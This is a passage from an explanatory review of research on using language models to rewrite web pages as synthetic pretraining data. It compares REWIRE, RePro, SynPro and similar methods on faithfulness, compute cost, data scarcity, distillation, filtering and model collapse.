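Two of these studies measured how faithful the rewrites are to the original pages. Yu and Xiong took 30,000 pages, listed each page's key points and checked whether the rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted them. RePro's rewrites supported 95% of the points. They omitted up to 92% fewer points than rewrites from the two methods that rely on prompting, WRAP and REWIRE.

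Huang and colleagues had a large language model compare 700,000 documents before and after rewriting. REWIRE's approach lost information and introduced factual errors more often than either RePro or DataOrchestra. The same model had helped to train DataOrchestra, so DataOrchestra's good result should be treated with some caution. This does not affect the comparison between REWIRE and RePro, and the model's judgments matched those of human reviewers in over 86% of a sample. But the rewriter was again Qwen3-4B. The original 70-billion-parameter model stores more knowledge and may make fewer mistakes when it expands a page.

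One page that Yu and Xiong ran through several methods illustrates the difference. It lists five facts about Gallipoli: its location, who attacked it in 1915, the campaign's other name, the number of deaths, and the Allies' withdrawal. An advertising label and data from the web crawler surround the list. RePro's version removes both, keeps the five facts, and makes small additions such as "Despite initial advances".

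REWIRE's version is a six-paragraph essay that adds the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, three named battles and Winston Churchill's resignation, none of which the original page mentions. Most of the added history is accurate and might well teach a model something. But the essay also says Mustafa Kemal led the Ottoman forces, when he was a divisional commander under the German general Otto Liman von Sanders. A reader with only the original page could not tell this error from the accurate additions.

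Such errors need not lower benchmark scores. Huang and colleagues suggest that free expansion is also what gives REWIRE its edge on knowledge tests.

### The cost of different rewriters

Yu and Xiong calculate that RePro's 1B-parameter rewriter takes 727 hours on an H100 chip to rewrite 72 billion tokens, including 29 hours of training. For the same job, WRAP takes 2,095 hours and REWIRE takes 63,360, 87 times as many as RePro. Niklaus and colleagues used a 1.7B-parameter rewriter to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 hours. They estimate that REWIRE took about 352,000 hours to produce 400 billion tokens.

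Both figures for REWIRE work out to 880 hours per billion tokens, the same rate REWIRE reported, so they are one estimate repeated, not separate measurements. The size of the gap is still believable because the rewriters differ in size by a factor of 40 to 70.

The gap is wider for text that reaches a training set. Only 44.4 billion of REWIRE's 400 billion tokens passed its filter and were released, so each billion released tokens took about 7,900 hours to produce. FinePhrase, which keeps its output, took about 30 hours per billion. Rewrites that took fewer hours can be reused for many models, just as REWIRE's can.

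### Whether poor pages are worth rewriting

The original experiments did not show how much of REWIRE's benefit came from discarded pages. Yu and Xiong measured this for RePro by leaving out every rewrite of a page from the top tenth, so the remaining rewrites all came from pages a filter would have discarded. Without the top-tenth rewrites, CORE at 400M was 0.211, compared with 0.217 for the full method, so 77.2% of the gain over raw text remained.

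Niklaus and colleagues included pages of even lower quality. They used a 1B-parameter model to rewrite web pages as tutorials, and compared good pages, rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for educational value, with poor ones, rated 0 or 1.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Good raw text alone | 11.82 |
| Good raw text + rewrites of good pages | 14.30 |
| Good raw text + rewrites of poor pages | 12.99 |
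| Poor raw text alone | 8.83 |
| Poor raw text + rewrites of poor pages | 9.63 |

Replacing half of the good raw text with rewrites of poor pages raised the score by 1.2 points. Rewrites of good pages raised it more, but the difference depends on the prompt. When the rewriter produced lists of questions and answers instead of tutorials, rewrites of poor pages scored 14.39 and rewrites of good pages scored 14.45. The comparison has no control that mixes good and poor raw text without rewriting, so some of the gain could come from the wider range of subjects that poor pages add to a set of educational ones.

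A study of Portuguese seems to point the other way. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026), in *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, took two models pretrained mainly on English and trained them further on Portuguese web text. They picked 10 billion tokens of pages with high scores for educational or scientific content and 10 billion with low scores. A separate 7B model rewrote each set in four styles modelled on WRAP's. After 30 billion tokens of training, rewriting the high-scoring pages had raised the trained 7B model's score on 44 Portuguese tasks by 3.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100, while rewriting the low-scoring pages had raised it by 0.5.

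The 3.4-point figure is somewhat too high, because the model trained on good raw text had already passed its peak by then. The difference between the models' peak scores is 2.5 points. The models with rewrites also had about 40 billion distinct tokens to learn from, while the others repeated the same 10 billion, so part of the improvement may come from less repetition. Each result comes from a single run. The results for the 1.1B model were quite different. Its best score with poor pages fell from 15.1 to 13.8 when Almeida and colleagues added rewrites, and it scored as well with poor raw text as with good pages and rewrites.

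Even taken at face value, the Portuguese result at 7B is compatible with the others, because Almeida and colleagues tested a different use of rewriting. They added rewrites of poor pages to the original poor pages. The matching comparison in the table above also shows a small gain of 0.8 points, from 8.83 to 9.63, while adding rewrites of good pages to good raw text gained 2.5. Good pages therefore benefited more from rewriting in both studies. REWIRE is for developers who already have good raw text and need more. The relevant gain for them is the 1.2 points from adding rewritten poor pages to good raw text, which Almeida and colleagues did not try.

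The kind of rewriting may also matter. The Portuguese rewriter was meant to keep each page's content, so it could do little for a page that had none. The difference between good and poor pages was widest on exam questions, where the 7B model scored 34.1 with rewritten good pages and 21.3 with rewritten poor ones. REWIRE's rewriter could have supplied some of the missing information, but the text would then have depended on the rewriter's own knowledge.

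Some pages are not worth rewriting. In Huang and colleagues' experiments at 0.5B, deleting passages with no useful content, and changing nothing else, raised the average score from 37.63 to 38.88. Rewriting everything with REWIRE's approach raised it only to 38.26. REWIRE's second filter can also remove such pages, but only after the rewriter has used computation to rewrite them.

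## Scaling studies and the debates over data scarcity and synthetic text

### How much time a doubling would buy

Nguyen and colleagues present REWIRE as a way past the data wall, the point when training sets will have used up the public human text that is good enough for training. They take the date from a forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, which gives an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. The forecast is based on an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of such text, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This estimate already allows for training on the same text for several epochs.

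When the text would run out depends on how developers train models. For a fixed amount of computation, a model performs best with about 20 training tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the text would last until about 2028. Developers often train smaller models on more text because small models cost less to run. If they did this moderately, the text would run out in 2027.

In 2022 Epoch AI expected good text to run out by 2024. It postponed that date after other researchers found that carefully filtered web text can outperform books and scientific papers as training data, and that models can train on the same text several times. In September 2025 it moved the date earlier, writing in *AI in 2030* that public text could plausibly run out before 2027. It still expects developers to find enough data until 2030, partly from images and other media and partly from synthetic data, by which it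 mainly means material for training models to reason, not rewritten web pages.

In REWIRE's experiments, adding rewritten text worked at least as well as doubling the amount of crawled text. If that held at full scale, it would delay the exhaustion of web text by about a year, because the text needed for training roughly doubles each year. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used for training grows four- to fivefold each year, and at a constant 20 tokens per parameter, the text required grows with the square root of computation. Meta's training sets grew faster than that, from 2 trillion tokens to 15 trillion between two generations of Llama, or almost three doublings. It is unknown whether REWIRE's result holds at full scale, since its longest run used 276 billion tokens, less than a fiftieth of Llama 3's total.

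### Whether the gains are distillation

REWIRE's rewriter belongs to the Llama 3 family, which Meta trained on over 40 times as much text as the largest pool in the main REWIRE experiments. The rewrites may help mainly because they pass on what the rewriter learned from that extra text. This would not matter to developers of small models, who can always use a stronger model as the rewriter. But a laboratory training its strongest model has no stronger one to use, and such laboratories are the most likely to run out of text.

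If the rewriter's knowledge were the main benefit, larger rewriters should produce better training text. In the tests by Niklaus and colleagues, they mostly did not, and the same held when the new model had 6.2 billion parameters. That model scored 16.85 when trained on maths problems rewritten by a 1B model and 16.69 when the rewriter had 27B parameters. REWIRE's large MMLU gain at 7B, however, suggests that the rewriter's knowledge does matter. Comparing rewriter sizes can't settle the question, because even a 1B rewriter has usually trained on far more text than the new models in these experiments. A cleaner test is to train the rewriter on the same text as the new model.

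Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, ran such a test. They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss, which is its error in predicting unseen text:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

- A/N^α shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows.
- B/D^β shrinks as the number of training tokens, D, grows.
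- E(R) is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set became. It depends on the rewrite fraction, R. One part of it rises as raw text gets scarce in the mixture and another rises as rewrites get scarce, so the best value of R can lie in between.
- F(R, D, T) is a penalty for repetition. It is zero until the model has seen all T available raw tokens once, and it grows with each further epoch. Rewrites reduce it by taking the place of repeated raw text.

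The researchers estimated the remaining constants from many small training runs. They also counted the computation used for rewriting, including reading each original. When total computation is fixed, more rewriting therefore leaves less for training.

In Roberts and colleagues' first setting, raw text was plentiful but computation was limited. The raw text came from FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, and the rewrites came from FinePhrase, whose rewriter has 1.7 billion parameters. For general web text, the best rewrite fraction rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to a predicted 32% at 10²², about the computation of REWIRE's longer 7B runs. One reason for the rise is that rewriting uses a smaller share of the total computation as the new model grows. The prediction was based on runs with at most a thirty-third as many operations. Roberts and colleagues also trained four models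 at 10²² operations, with rewrite fractions of 0, 32, 50 and 100%, and the 32% model had the lowest loss.

Kang and colleagues (2025) had earlier reached a similar figure by training over a thousand models on raw text mixed with either rephrased pages or newly written textbook-style text. The best mixtures with rephrased pages were about 30% rewrites. As in REWIRE's experiments, rephrased text alone did worse than raw text. Kang and colleagues did not count the compute used for rewriting. Qin and colleagues (2026) had projected from models of at most 600 million parameters that paraphrases would stop helping models above 7 billion. But rewrites still helped the 22-billion-parameter models that Roberts and colleagues trained with 10²² operations.

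The best of these models also predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text, with a tenth of the rewriter's training computation. The model trained only on raw text already beat the rewriter on six of those ten, which weakens the result as evidence against distillation. Adding rewrites helped most on programming languages, where loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694 bits per byte. That gain looks a lot like distillation, because the rewriter had trained on much more code than FineWeb-Edu contains.

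The second setting is closer to the situation of a laboratory that has run out of new training text. Each new model had between 550 million and 3 billion parameters and only 5 billion tokens of raw text. Its rewriter was a model of the same size that had trained once on the same tokens. Models don't follow instructions well straight after pretraining, so the researchers fine-tuned each rewriter on 1,000 documents rewritten by GLM-5.2, an outside model. These examples totaled 7 million tokens, probably too few to add much knowledge.

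At every size, the best mixture had a lower loss than the best run on raw text alone, even when the researchers stopped that run at its best point. The best share of rewritten text increased with the amount of training. For the 3B model, it rose from 13% with enough computation for three epochs of raw text to 71% with enough for 24. Raw text alone did better on question answering up to a budget of six epochs, but the overall result shows that rewriting can help without a stronger model.

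The distillation objection could still apply to REWIRE. Roberts and colleagues rewrote FineWeb-Edu pages into FinePhrase's formats, such as tables and tutorials, and most of those pages already have enough content for this. REWIRE prompts the rewriter to supply what a poor page lacks, and a 3B model trained on 5 billion tokens would have little to add. When the researchers replaced FineWeb-Edu with DCLM text, which REWIRE also uses, rewrites still helped, but less. A direct test would use REWIRE's prompt on discarded pages with a rewriter trained on the same pool.

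Their best rewrite fractions don't apply to REWIRE either. In the 22B experiment, producing a rewritten token took about 5% as much computation as training on it, whereas REWIRE's rewriting took about ten times as much as training its 7B model.

### Whether discarded pages need rewriting

REWIRE is based on the assumption that most pages that score below the classifier's threshold are not worth training on as they are. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that with enough computation it is best not to filter. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from unfiltered Common Crawl and trained models on the samples and on filtered versions of them, for many epochs where necessary. They then compared the lowest loss that models could reach with each training set, however much computation that took.

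Mohri and colleagues tried five filters on the 670-million-token sample, including the RefinedWeb rules and the full DCLM-Baseline procedure. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. A 15-million-parameter model did not, and for most of the filters it probably never would have. Larger models even benefited from extra web pages whose words had been shuffled. The researchers suggest that a large model can keep junk separate from useful text, while a small one lacks the capacity.

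They expect real harm only from text that looks good but is wrong, such as a fluent page that gives Copenhagen as the capital of France. Such pages seem to be rare in Common Crawl. In a small check on four MMLU subjects, pages that supported the right answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least ten to one. REWIRE could make such errors more common, because its rewriter can add false statements to a page in polished prose.

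Unfiltered text needs a great deal of computation to outperform filtered text. With a 1B model, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one epoch for the 670-million-token sample, three for a 2-billion-token sample and ten for the 10-billion-token one. Larger models needed fewer epochs. Extending these trends to the full 240 trillion tokens, the researchers project that using no filter would become the best choice at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far and ten times what Epoch AI forecasts for 2030.

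Little of this conflicts with REWIRE's results. Nguyen and colleagues found no benefit in loosening the filter from the top 10% to the top 20%, but they trained for only a few epochs, and Mohri and colleagues agree that filters help when computation is limited. DCLM-Baseline keeps 2.1% of the 670-million-token sample, or about 14 million tokens, so a model must repeat them hundreds of times in a long run. The smallest set of filtered raw text in the REWIRE experiments was 500 times larger. The projection to 10³⁰ operations compares Common Crawl with RefinedWeb, so it concerns pages that the rules removed, which REWIRE never recycles.

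Rewriting would also take far less compute than the 10³⁰ operations at which filters are projected to become unnecessary. DCLM-RefinedWeb has roughly 38 trillion tokens, since its top tenth has 3.8 trillion. Rewriting all of it with a 70B model would take about 10²⁵ operations, a hundred-thousandth of that projection and around 2% of the largest training run. Mohri and colleagues add that synthetic text might raise the compute at which filters stop helping even further, because it gives the model more good text to learn from.

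### Rewriting against repetition

A developer who has run out of new raw text can rewrite or repeat the existing text. The developers of RePro compared the two options with models that had only a tenth of the text their size called for. Yu and Xiong (2026) introduce SynPro in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. They use a 1B-parameter rewriter to paraphrase good pages and turn them into questions and other exercises. Whenever the model being trained stops improving, they retrain the rewriter to favour material the model has not yet learned.

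In these experiments, SynPro was worth 5.2 times as much raw text as repetition for a 400M model, 3.7 times for a 1.1B model and 3.4 times for a 2B model. The 2B model trained with SynPro averaged 58.6% accuracy on nine tasks, compared with 54.5% for repetition and 57.8% for a model that had fresh raw text throughout. Removing the reward for faithfulness lowered accuracy at 400M from 50.3% to 48.5%.

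These multiples are larger than REWIRE's doubling, but they come from a comparison with a weaker baseline. The models trained on raw text alone saw it 13 to 18 times, compared with four times in REWIRE's main experiments. The distillation objection also still partly applies to SynPro, because its rewriter had trained on far more text than the new models.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested how much a model gains from repeated paraphrases of the same pages. They trained a 300M-parameter model on 200 million tokens of DCLM text, along with up to 32 paraphrases of each page written by an 8B Llama model. With all 32 paraphrases, the model did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much raw text, but the gain had nearly levelled off by then.

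Arranging the text differently helped more. The multiple rose to 1.64 when Kim and colleagues joined all the versions of a page into one long "megadoc", and to 1.80 when they instead inserted generated explanations between the parts of the original page. They also found that a new model five times larger gained more from the same rewriter. They take this as evidence that the gains don't come purely from distillation, since a stronger model should have less to learn from a fixed teacher.

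### Model collapse

*The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov et al., 2023) is the best-known warning against synthetic training text. A model reproduces common patterns more reliably than rare ones, so its output varies less than the text it learned from. A second model trained on that output has fewer rare cases to learn from and produces even fewer, so unusual facts and phrasings disappear over several generations.

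The warning about model collapse applies most clearly when synthetic text replaces real text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers can avoid collapse by letting synthetic text accumulate alongside the real text. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes the research the same way but notes that avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee that the extra text improves a model.

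The REWIRE experiments cover only one generation of rewriting. To test for collapse, the new model would have to rewrite pages for a successor, and so on for several rounds. SynPro comes a little closer because Yu and Xiong update the rewriter up to three times, but the rewriter always works from the original pages. When they sorted texts into eight clusters by meaning, 99.2% of SynPro's paraphrases stayed in the same cluster as their originals, compared with 42.2% for the same rewriter before its special training. But SynPro's text was more predictable than raw text, so it had lost some variety.

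Stanford HAI reports an estimate by the company Graphite that AI has written more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. A developer who applied REWIRE to a recent crawl would therefore often be rewriting text that a model had already written. None of these experiments covers that case. The DCLM pool predates 2023, and Roberts and colleagues deliberately left out pages crawled later.

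### Use by model developers

Synthetic text is already common in pretraining. Niklaus and colleagues list Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and NVIDIA's models among those trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. Kim and colleagues also cite Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3. Both lists cover several kinds of synthetic text, so they don't show how much of it is rewritten web pages, or whether a quality filter had discarded any of those pages.

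Developers are also paying for more human text. Amazon, for example, licensed *New York Times* content for training in May 2025. In April 2026, Stanford HAI judged that there was still no definitive evidence that synthetic text could fully make up for a shortage of real text in pretraining. Six months later, results from Roberts and colleagues strengthened the case for mixtures, but mixtures also depend on a supply of raw text.

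Neither Niklaus et al. nor Kim et al. name a released model trained on REWIRE's text. The non-commercial licence covers only the published rewrites, so a company could still apply the method to its own crawl with a different rewriter.
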